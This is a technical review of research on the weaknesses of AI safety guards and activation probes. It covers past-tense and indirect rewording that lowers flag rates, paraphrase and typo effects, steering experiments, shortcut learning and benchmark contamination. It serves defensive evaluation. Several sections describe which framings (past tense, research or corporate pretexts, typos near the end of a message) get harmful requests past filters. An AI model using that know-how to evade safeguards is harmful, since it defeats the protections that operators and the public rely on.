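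The input filters on OpenAI's o1 models blocked 78% of the present-tense requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found this incidentally. They had no access to the filters and did not tune their questions to get past them. Their rewriter could change more than the tense, for example by turning a command into a question or leaving out detail, so the 51-point drop does not measure the effect of explicitness alone.

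Past-tense questions worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. The researchers attribute this to telltale words in such requests, which are often enough to trigger a refusal. That fits the idea that safeguards respond heavily to what a user states openly.

### The harm reading inside a guard

A guard built on a language model computes activations on the way to its verdict, and these offer a view of what changes as the wording softens. Karne looked for a "harm direction" inside Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The direction runs from the average activations of the harmless prompts to those of the harmful ones. A request's harm reading is its position along that direction. For one layer, and slightly simplified,

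$$r(x)=\frac{d\cdot h(x)-m}{s},\qquad d=\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the vector of activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the verdict, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of *d*·*h* over the harmless WildChat prompts. A reading of 2 is therefore two standard deviations above the mean for harmless prompts.

Karne reports the readings separately for requests that the protected model answered and refused. Averaged over all 647 requests, they are:

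| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt | Reading that 1% of harmless prompts exceed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.37 | 2.86 | 3.78 | 2.89 |
| Qwen3Guard | 2.56 | 3.93 | 4.39 | 3.47 |

The readings fall as the wording becomes less direct, even though the request stays the same. In Qwen3Guard, the average indirect request still reads 2.56 standard deviations above the average harmless prompt, but it falls below 3.47, the threshold that only 1% of harmless prompts exceed. The threshold is that high because some harmless prompts have very high readings. If the harmless readings followed a bell curve, it would be 2.33, and the average indirect request would exceed it.

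The harm reading is only part of what determines the verdict. With the threshold at 1%, the reading alone would catch about 26% of the indirect requests in Qwen3Guard, while the model's actual verdict catches 40%. In Llama Guard 3 the two figures are closer, at roughly 12% and 15%. Even when the reading and the flag rate fall together, the drop in the reading might only be a side effect of whatever changes the verdict.

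### Pushing a guard's activations towards bluntness

Steering is a way to test cause and effect. A researcher changes a model's activations directly, leaves the input text alone and watches what happens to the output. Karne steered Qwen3Guard as follows:

1. Split the requests into two halves. In one half, subtract the activations of each indirect version from those of its blunt version and average the differences. This gives an "explicitness direction" for each of eight layers.
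2. From the other half, take the indirect requests that the protected model had answered. Qwen3Guard normally flags 26% of these.
3. While the guard processes each request, add the explicitness direction to the activations of every prompt token in all eight layers.
4. Record the verdict, then repeat with pushes of different sizes.

In symbols, the activations in layer ℓ change from *h* to

$$h'_{\ell}=h_{\ell}+\alpha\,s_{\ell}\,e_{\ell}$$

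where *e* is the explicitness direction with length 1, *s* is now the average distance between the indirect and blunt versions in that layer, and α sets the size of the push. At α = 1, the push in each layer equals that average distance.

Karne compared this with three other directions, each scaled to the same length. A random direction tests whether any disturbance would make the guard flag more. A version of the explicitness direction without its harm component, the part that runs along the harm direction, tests whether the push works only by raising the harm reading. A direction learned from 450 harmless WildChat prompts, which Karne had rewritten at the same three levels, tests whether the effect depends on harmful examples. The table gives the share of requests that the guard flagged:

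| Push (α) | Explicitness | Harm component removed | Learned from harmless text | Random |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 35% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

At α = 0.5, the explicitness push raised the flag rate from 26% to 91%, while a random push had almost no effect. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation. However, a random direction is a weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it will be nearly at right angles to any direction the guard uses.

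Removing the harm component left about half of the gain at α = 0.5, and the harm reading moved by only 0.2 standard deviations. Bluntness can therefore change the verdict in a way that the harm reading does not capture. This effect could still depend on information about harm, because a difference between two averages gives only one direction and a guard may represent harm along several.

The direction learned from harmless text worked nearly as well as the original. At α = 0.5, it also raised the harm reading by 2.5 standard deviations, compared with 2.4 for the original. So moving the guard's activations towards those of bluntly worded but harmless text raises its harm reading for a request. However, the harmless prompts were rewritten with the same instructions, which call for charged vocabulary at the blunt level, so the direction may partly reflect that alarming tone.

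The pushes are also larger than the scale of α suggests. For requests that the protected model refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one, Qwen3Guard's harm reading differed by 2.1 standard deviations between the two versions. The explicitness push shifts the reading by 3.3 standard deviations at α = 1, probably because the additions in successive layers accumulate. A push with a more natural effect on the reading would lie between α = 0.2 and α = 0.5, where the guard flags between 57% and 91% of the requests, which is still a large effect.

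In this one guard, a change along the explicitness direction is enough to reverse many verdicts while the text stays the same. It is not yet known whether natural rewording lowers scores mainly through this change, or whether other guards would respond the same way. Karne describes the result as consistent with the other evidence, not as proof. Pushing harmless queries in the same direction would show whether the guard simply starts flagging everything, and pushing blunt requests towards the indirect end would show whether it stops flagging them.

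### Paraphrased replies

Ordinary paraphrasing can also change a guard's verdict, even when it isn't meant to soften the text. Pinneri and Louizos tested this in *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) on six open guards: two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. They paraphrased the replies that a guard checks, not the users' queries, so their results apply more to output guards than to input guards.

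A small language model wrote replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection about hate speech, and then paraphrased each reply. The same model filtered out paraphrases that had changed the meaning. The guards gave each text a safety score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the border between unsafe and safe. The label flip rate is the share of replies for which at least one paraphrase gets a different label from the original:

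$$\text{LFR}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\,a\in A_i:\ \text{label}(a)\neq\text{label}(a_i)\big]$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the original reply, *A*ᵢ is its set of paraphrases and *m* is the number of replies. Pinneri and Louizos grouped the replies by the score of the original:

| Verdict on the original reply | Safety score | Label flip rate, lowest to highest of six guards |
|---|---|---:|
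| Confidently unsafe | 0 to 0.25 | 35.7% to 75.0% |
| Ambiguous | 0.25 to 0.75 | 23.6% to 83.3% |
| Confidently safe | 0.75 to 1 | 0.06% to 0.80% |

A flip in the confidently unsafe row means that a guard would let through a paraphrase of a reply it had firmly rejected. The label flip rate counts a set as flipped if even one paraphrase flips, so the chance that a given paraphrase gets through may be much lower than the rate in the table. For example, if each reply had ten paraphrases and each independently had a 7% chance of flipping, the label flip rate would be 52%.

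The confidently unsafe groups also appear to be small. Pinneri and Louizos do not give the group sizes, but the lowest rate, 35.71%, matches 5 flips among 14 replies, and another, 53.12%, matches 17 among 32. These sizes are only guesses, because multiples of them could produce the same percentages. If the first group does have 14 replies, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 61%.

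Some of the flips may also be correct, because a guard should score a hateful reply differently if the paraphrase makes it milder. Pinneri and Louizos tested their paraphrase filter on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs that the filter accepted as equivalent had a rating of at least 4 out of 5. A stricter confidence setting raised this to 83% but rejected most of the true paraphrases.

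A smaller test avoids this problem because people wrote and checked the paraphrases. It includes about 18 ways of declining to answer. Llama Guard 3 gave each an average safety score above 0.95, but some scores fell sharply after particular prompts. "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" averaged 0.976, but in at least one case its score differed from the standard refusal's by 0.988. In another example, a guard scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." at 0.41. The word "unsafe" may have lowered the second score.

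### Typos and neutral rewording

Some rewording hardly affects guards. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, studied guards that approve or block each action of an AI agent, such as sending a payment. They reworded the users' instructions in six ways, including typos, terse phrasing, casual phrasing and extra politeness, and kept the agent's actions the same. After they subtracted the effect of a placebo change in spacing, no general-purpose model acting as a guard changed more than 1.4% of its verdicts. Guards built for agents were somewhat more sensitive, changing 1.3% to 3.5% of their verdicts on average.

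This does not contradict Karne's results, because the rewordings were not meant to hide an aim and the guards could see the action they were judging. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the steadiest guards, gave the same verdicts even when Demirkiran and Ernstberger withheld the user's instruction, so the instruction's wording could hardly have affected them. A guard that sees only the user's query has no such action to judge.

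Typos can do more damage to an activation probe. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe that reads activations only at the end of the user's message. They then added an average of 3.3 typos per message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or mistyping the final punctuation. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of malicious prompts that the probe missed rose from 2.6% to 14.6%, while AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The median score of malicious prompts hardly changed, but the scores of the worst-affected 5% fell by about 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

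A typo strongly changes the activations at its own token, but most of the effect fades within about ten tokens, so a probe that reads only the end of the message is vulnerable to errors near the end. This is a different cause from the loss of explicitness in Karne's experiment. Probes that read the whole message lost at most 0.5 points of recall. When David and colleagues added fixed text after the message and trained the probe to read at the end of that text, it lost 0.6 points.

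Under much heavier corruption, with a typo in every second word, the single-position probe lost 6.9 points. A probe that averages all positions in the message equally lost 16.8, because so many of those positions were corrupted. Probes that give more weight to the most informative positions lost just under 4. David and colleagues did not test text guards, which often have instructions after the user's message and may get some of the same protection from them.

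## What a guard learns from the datasets it is trained on

The guards that Karne tested responded to blunt wording as well as to harm. One plausible reason is that most harmful training examples are blunt, so bluntness predicts the label. Shortcut learning occurs when a model comes to rely on a feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to harm. It is easy to overlook because the guard still scores well on test data from the same sources as its training data.

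### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains a guard on 1,000 harmful requests from a public collection of one-line commands and 1,000 harmless messages from an office email archive, all of which open with a greeting. The rule "flag anything without a greeting" labels all 2,000 correctly. Once the guard has learned that rule, there are no errors left for training to reduce, so nothing pushes it to learn what makes a request harmful. If the developer sets aside 200 of the examples at random as a test, the rule labels those correctly too.

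In live traffic, greetings have little to do with harm:

| Live queries | Number | No greeting, so flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Harmless | 900 | 600 | 67% |

After a perfect test score, the guard flags harmless queries slightly more often than harmful ones.

Real datasets can come close to this. AgentHarm-Traj contains 731 recorded steps taken by AI agents, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) found in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* that the subset a step came from determines its label in every case. A guard could learn this as a shortcut, but its input may not reveal the subset.

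A lookup table built for a similar dataset, AgentDojo-Traj, classifies each step only by whether its software tool usually appears in safe or unsafe training steps. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.901 when the training and test steps came from the same domains, such as banking or travel. On domains left out of training, it fell to 0.495. Only 17.3% of the steps use a tool that also appears in another domain, so the table had no entry for most steps in the left-out domains.

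### Leaving out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how far such tests overstate the performance of activation probes. Its benchmark combines 18 public datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The malicious samples include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or other material an AI system reads. The harmless ones include office emails and everyday requests to chatbots.

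Fomin merged two similar datasets for testing, which left 17. Six contain only malicious samples, five contain only harmless ones and six contain both. Based on the published counts, someone who knew only which dataset a sample came from could guess its label correctly about 90% of the time by picking the more common label in that dataset.

The main probe is linear and uses the activations from the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the user's message. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. Fomin first tested it by five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles the samples, splits them into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. Every dataset therefore contributes to both training and testing.

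Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) keeps one dataset entirely out of training:

$$\text{LODO}_i=\text{Metric}\big(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\,D_i\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the full collection, $D_i$ is the dataset left out, and $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ is a probe trained on all the others. The metric can be accuracy, for example. Fomin repeated this for each of the 17 datasets and pooled the scores to compute one AUROC per model:

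| Model whose activations the probe reads | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, held-out datasets | Published gap, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The AUROCs in the last row imply a gap of 16.9, not 16.5. For Llama, the probe ranked the malicious sample below the harmless one in about 4 of every 1,000 pairs in cross-validation, and in 88 of every 1,000 on held-out datasets.

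Part of this increase may come from the pooling, because each held-out dataset has its own probe and the probes' scores need not share a scale. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. However, ranking was also poor within some datasets, with AUROC as low as 0.655.

For six datasets, Fomin compared the probe's accuracy on their official test samples, after training on other samples from the same dataset, with its accuracy when the whole dataset was left out:

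| Dataset | Accuracy, same dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (harmless office emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset (prompt injections and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
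| safeguard (prompt attacks and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies come from different pools of samples, so the gaps between them are approximate. Half of the samples in jayavibhav are malicious, so random guessing would score 50%, compared with the probe's 69.1%.

Results also varied between datasets of the same kind. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks, but when Fomin left each out of the training data in turn, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench. When Fomin left out both, accuracy on the pair fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so much of the probe's success on one dataset depended on training on the other.

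Cross-validation does not show where a probe will fail. On InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections in the output of software tools, the held-out probe caught 98.9% of attacks using Llama's activations and none using the smallest Qwen model's, though both probes had scored above 0.99 in cross-validation.

A probe may perform worse on a held-out dataset because it relied on shortcuts that no longer work, or because the dataset contains attacks unlike any in training. LODO measures the combined effect of both, so Fomin also looked for shortcuts directly.

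### Which features depend on one dataset

For this, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. A probe on these features gives each a weight, and Fomin measured how well that weight survives when a dataset is left out:

$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

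Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature *j* after training on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset *i* is left out. The smallest ratio is the feature's coefficient retention.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0, and retraining without each of three datasets in turn changes that weight to 1.9, 2.1 and 0.3. The ratios to the original weight are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.15. Retention is the lowest ratio, 0.15, so most of the feature's weight depended on the third dataset. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5.

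By this measure, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 (44%) on Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

A feature with low retention may still be related to harm. If only one dataset contains attempts to extract a password, a feature that responds to such attempts will lose its weight when that dataset is left out, even if the feature is useful. Mosscap, the password dataset, accounts for six of Llama's shortcut features, so some of those six may be related to harm.

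The datasets are easy to tell apart. A classifier trained to identify a sample's dataset from the sparse features was right 96.6% of the time. Guessing evenly among the 18 datasets would give 5.6% accuracy, and always choosing the largest would give about 14%. With the raw activations that the main probe uses, the classifier was right 89.1% of the time. A probe could therefore use information about which dataset a sample came from, but these results don't show that it does.

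Some evidence suggests that the probe uses information about which dataset an example came from. Fomin found that 9.2% of the probe's weight vector lies along the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the dataset, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions.

### Seven remedies

If dataset identity and harm were separate signals, a developer could remove one and keep the other. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and the last in this table on Gemma:

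| Remedy | Change in held-out score, in points |
|---|---:|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give samples from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Do the same more gently | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless samples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

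None came close to closing the gap. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy on one set of malicious emails by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4 points. Removing random directions changed almost nothing. The directions that identify a dataset apparently also carry information about harm, so the probe loses both kinds of information when they are removed.

Fomin also removed the 14 shortcut features found on Llama, and average AUROC across the mixed datasets only fell from 0.867 to 0.866. The probe hardly needs those 14 because other features seem to carry much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap. They could be a small part of a larger set of overlapping shortcuts, or the gap could come mostly from unfamiliar attacks.

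A later method, described in *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), helps a little. It adds an instruction to classify the user's message after that message, then reads the model's activations at the end of the instruction. On held-out datasets, this raised average AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen. Telling the model to sort messages into "A" and "B", without saying what the letters meant, worked about as well on Llama and Gemma. The method improves ranking on unfamiliar data, but David and Fomin don't claim that it closes the gap.

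### Text classifiers and the form of their input

Random test splits inflate the measured accuracy of text classifiers too. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on a random split and 75.5% on a test made up mostly of attack types withheld from training. In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt, because the same templates had produced both.

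Even a separate benchmark may overlap with a detector's training data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen prompt-injection detectors. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the attacks in the BIPIA benchmark but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, another benchmark, both at a 1% false-positive rate. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs.

PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks in InjecAgent, but only as short, standalone prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside the output of software tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that were in its training data and 55.8% of those that weren't. Only nine attacks were new to the training data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training on an attack's words helps little if the attack later arrives in another format.

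### Question words and commands

Individual words can also be shortcuts. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for them in WildGuard's training data using local mutual information:

$$\text{LMI}(w,y)=p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

This measure is high when a word *w* is common and appears with label *y* more often than the label's overall frequency would predict. The five strongest markers of harmless prompts were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Harmful prompts tended to be commands, with words such as "Write" and "Create". Tasawong and colleagues note that synthetic examples often repeat the same patterns.

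A guard that had learned this pattern would wrongly flag harmless commands. WildGuard's precision was 98.4% on XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless prompts have a similar mix of words to the harmless prompts in the training data. Its precision was 39.9% on the hard part of OR-Bench, where the mix is different. The published figures imply that WildGuard raised about 3 false flags and 183 correct ones on XSTest, and about 1,020 false flags and 678 correct ones on OR-Bench.

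The mix of words can't explain all of this. OR-Bench is a test of wrongful refusals, so its harmless prompts are also hard in other ways. XSTest's harmful prompts contain even more of the words associated with harmless training examples than its harmless prompts do. A guard that relied on these words alone would have missed most of the harmful prompts, but WildGuard caught 91.5% of them.

Tasawong and colleagues also varied such words without changing what the prompts asked for. This shifted the verdicts of both guards they tested, far more for Nvidia's NemoGuard than for WildGuard.

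They then tried to subtract the effect of keywords from WildGuard's scores. Shuffling a prompt's words destroys most of its meaning but keeps the keywords, so the guard's score for the shuffled prompt gives an estimate of their effect. At full strength, the correction had these results, averaged over six benchmarks:

| WildGuard's scores | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 93.6% | 69.2% |
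| Minus the effect of words associated with harm | 86.3% | 75.0% |
| Minus the effect of words associated with harmlessness | 95.0% | 65.1% |

Each correction improves one measure and worsens the other. The keywords do carry some information about harm, so discounting them also loses correct verdicts.

Guards that check replies can similarly learn to rely on signs of refusal. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuard's training collection are labeled "unharmful". They also found that guards trained on more varied safe replies rely less on signs of refusal.

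Activation probes also depend on keywords, although researchers disagree about how much. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when highly predictive words were removed. But a probe with no useful information would score about 0.5, so removing the words must have either introduced a misleading pattern or left one behind.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a more moderate result. Its probes clearly outperformed a classifier that used only words on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes the same error on harmless prompts that contain sensitive biological terms.

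### Social-media filters on chatbot traffic

The problem was already visible when chatbots first became popular. Most toxicity classifiers were trained on social media posts, where people tend to state their views outright, but chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 queries to Vicuna, an open chatbot, and labelled the toxic ones.

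OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7% of the toxic queries, and Perspective, another toxicity classifier, caught 2.7%. Both rarely raised false alarms, with precision of 84.3% and 90.9%. Perspective missed so many toxic queries largely because of its threshold. Lin and colleagues used the recommended 0.7 in this test, but they had also used a far lower cut-off to screen out queries that were almost certainly harmless and so save labelling work. In a trial, that cut-off missed only one of 48 toxic queries, though roughly 40% of all queries scored above it. Perspective's scores were therefore still of some use in separating toxic queries from harmless ones in this new kind of text.

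The team also trained the same small language model on different datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat. Training on six older datasets combined gave an F1 score of 42.7%. Training on ToxicChat's training half gave 72.1%, although some of the older datasets were ten times larger. Some of that advantage probably comes from learning what these particular annotators counted as toxic.

Later guards do much better on ToxicChat. Tasawong and colleagues tested six of them in 2025 and found F1 scores ranging from 56.8% for Llama Guard 3 to 75.6% for NemoGuard. WildGuard's recall was 91.2%.

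### The PAN 2026 safety task

In a recent competition, scores again fell sharply from validation to test. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which teams judge whether an AI system's written reasoning is safe. The AI system's queries include open requests for harmful content, disguised requests, and harmless queries with alarming words. The organisers planned to use existing datasets for training and add reasoning from newer models to the test.

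Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, tried several classifiers. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes:

| Classifier | Validation | Test |
|---|---:|---:|
| XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Rules that look for refusals | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| Decision trees on 28 text features | 0.502 | 0.362 |

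XLM-RoBERTa's test score is very poor, since coin flips would score about 0.5 if the two classes were equally common. Condrey argues that validation on familiar data favours features that fail elsewhere. The table doesn't support Condrey's further claim that the best classifier in validation did worst on the test, because the two classifiers that led in validation also led on the test. Validation picked out the better methods but greatly overstated how well they would work.

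The cause seems to be mainly a change in length and language. The training texts were 8,000–12,000 characters long and in a single language, while the test texts averaged 424 characters and covered more than 15 languages. The classifiers classified reasoning rather than users' queries, so the result is only indirect evidence about input guards.

Condrey did better by splitting the task in two. A large language model judged whether the query was harmful, and a set of rules in 22 languages checked whether the reasoning contained a refusal. This method scored 0.640 on the test, and adding more language-model verdicts raised the score to 0.660. The winning team reached 0.75.

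## How far guards fall on new kinds of request, and when a miss is really a miss

A held-out dataset is new to a classifier, but it is still public and may share its style with other public datasets. For *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) wrote 145 new prompts and tested ten open guards on them and on 1,300 public ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell by only 6.5 points. Both drops are easy to misread because the two sets contain very different shares of harmful prompts and some of the "harmful" prompts look like ordinary questions.

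### The new prompts

Of the 145 new prompts, Young labelled 135 harmful. Of these, 47 present the request as research and 28 as corporate work, such as security testing. The others come in groups of ten and include emotional appeals, attempts to override a system's instructions, messages about mental health crises and questions at the edge of a policy.

Each guard was run once on each prompt, and rules converted its output into a verdict. Pooled across the guards, 96.8% of verdicts on the corporate prompts and 76.6% on the research prompts were wrong or unreadable. For the bluntly worded requests in JailbreakBench, the error rate ranged from 8.9% to 27.8% across categories.

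Parts of the public set are hard, though. About 700 of its 800 harmful prompts are jailbreaks, and the guards got more than half of those wrong too. Young counted 291 prompts that at least seven of the ten guards got wrong, and at least 146 of them must be public, because only 145 prompts are new.

### Accuracy gaps and recall gaps

The public set has 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new set has 135 and 10. (The harmless column in the paper's dataset table adds up to 610, but only the printed total of 510 fits the study's 1,445 prompts.) A guard that let everything through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. The 31-point drop would look like a failure to generalise, even though the guard behaved the same way on both sets.

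Recall avoids this problem. The paper doesn't give it separately for the two sets, but the published figures are enough to estimate it:

$$r_{\text{new}}=\frac{145\,a_{\text{new}}-10\,b}{135},\qquad r_{\text{public}}=\frac{935\,r-135\,r_{\text{new}}}{800}$$

Here *a*<sub>new</sub> is a guard's accuracy on the new prompts, *b* is the share of all harmless prompts it judged correctly, and *r* is its recall on all 935 harmful prompts. The estimate assumes that the guard did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general. If that is wrong, the estimated recall on the new set is off by at most about 7 points.

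Qwen3Guard, for example, judged 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. About 9 of those 49 were probably harmless, so it correctly judged about 40 of the 135 harmful prompts, or 30%.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new | Errors on harmless prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% | 9% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% | 8% |
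| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% | 12% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% | 10% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% | 6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% | 36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% | 34% |

(The paper gives no breakdown for the tenth guard, a community version of Llama Guard.)

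Qwen3Guard really did miss more harmful prompts, with recall falling by about 61 points. WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 also each lost around 40 points of recall or more. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy dropped by 26 points, but its recall only went from about 22% to 19%, a difference that chance could easily produce. It missed most of the harmful prompts in both sets.

Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and Llama Guard 3 1B each caught about half of the new harmful prompts but made errors on about a third of the harmless ones, so neither did much better than flagging at random. Their accuracy fell least, partly because it was low to begin with. Young suggests that this small drop may make them better choices where new attacks are likely, but that advice looks doubtful. WildGuard caught fewer of the new harmful prompts, 38%, but made errors on only 8% of the harmless ones.

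In some of these errors, the guard gave no usable verdict. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B got about half of the harmful prompts wrong but explicitly allowed only 12.5% of them. The rest of its errors were missing verdicts. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt as a chatbot would, sometimes producing the content it should have flagged, and Nemotron did the same in 13.6%. When a verdict is missing, the operator's software determines whether the request gets through.

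The sample of 135 harmful prompts is small, but it is large enough to establish that Qwen3Guard's recall fell, because the margin of error on a recall of 30% is about 8 points. A bigger limitation is that Young wrote the new prompts around framings that seemed likely to work, so ordinary harmful requests could give quite different numbers.

### Did the guards memorise the benchmarks?

Benchmark contamination occurs when test prompts, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data, so the model can score well by recognising them. Young raises this as a possible explanation for Qwen3Guard's high public score, but says the study can't prove it. The new prompts also differ from the public ones in style, and that alone could lower recall. Liu's study of prompt-injection detectors had stronger evidence of contamination, because it found the benchmark inputs in PIGuard's training data.

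Some evidence suggests that Qwen3Guard hasn't merely memorised public prompts. It flagged about 94% of Karne's direct and blunt requests, about half of which a language model had newly written. Even if every miss was on new text, it flagged nearly nine in ten of the new versions. Exact recall of the wording can't explain that result, though training on similar requests may have helped.

A guard's catch rate can also differ widely between public benchmarks. Harsh and colleagues found that the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught all 103 prompts they used from HarmBench but only 55% of the 154 from StrongREJECT. WildGuard caught every prompt in both sets. Because both benchmarks are public, the distinction between public and new prompts doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's gap.

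A cleaner way to see the effect of training data is to change only the data. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) introduces a guard called LR-Guard and trains three copies of it, each on a different dataset. The table gives their F1 scores on all three:

| Training data | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
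|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Each copy does best on the dataset it was trained on. On each of the other two, it scores 6 to 15 points below the copy trained on that dataset. These drops are much smaller than Qwen3Guard's, and part of each is probably due to different labelling rules.

A guard doesn't always do worse on topics missing from its training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed some risk topics from a guard's training data and then tested whether it still flagged prompts about them. The only notable drop was for copyright violations, where accuracy fell to 62.2%. However, all the prompts came from WildGuardMix, so their style was familiar even when the topic was new. A new style may be harder for a guard than a new topic, which would fit both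 this result and the losses on professional framings.

### Law, finance and code

General safety datasets contain little about the rules of particular professions. For *GuardSet-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents, including financial regulators' reports, bar association guidance and companies' codes of conduct. They then used language models with weak safety training to write examples that break each rule, along with safe examples on the same subject. The resulting benchmark has more than 100,000 examples in eight fields.

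The researchers tested 19 guards. Recall varied greatly, both between guards and between fields:

| Guard | Messaging | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 82% | 86% | 74% | 55% | 90% |
| WildGuard | 85% | 77% | 64% | 50% | 86% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55% | 61% | 66% | 29% | 76% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 49% | 49% | 49% | 8% | 70% |
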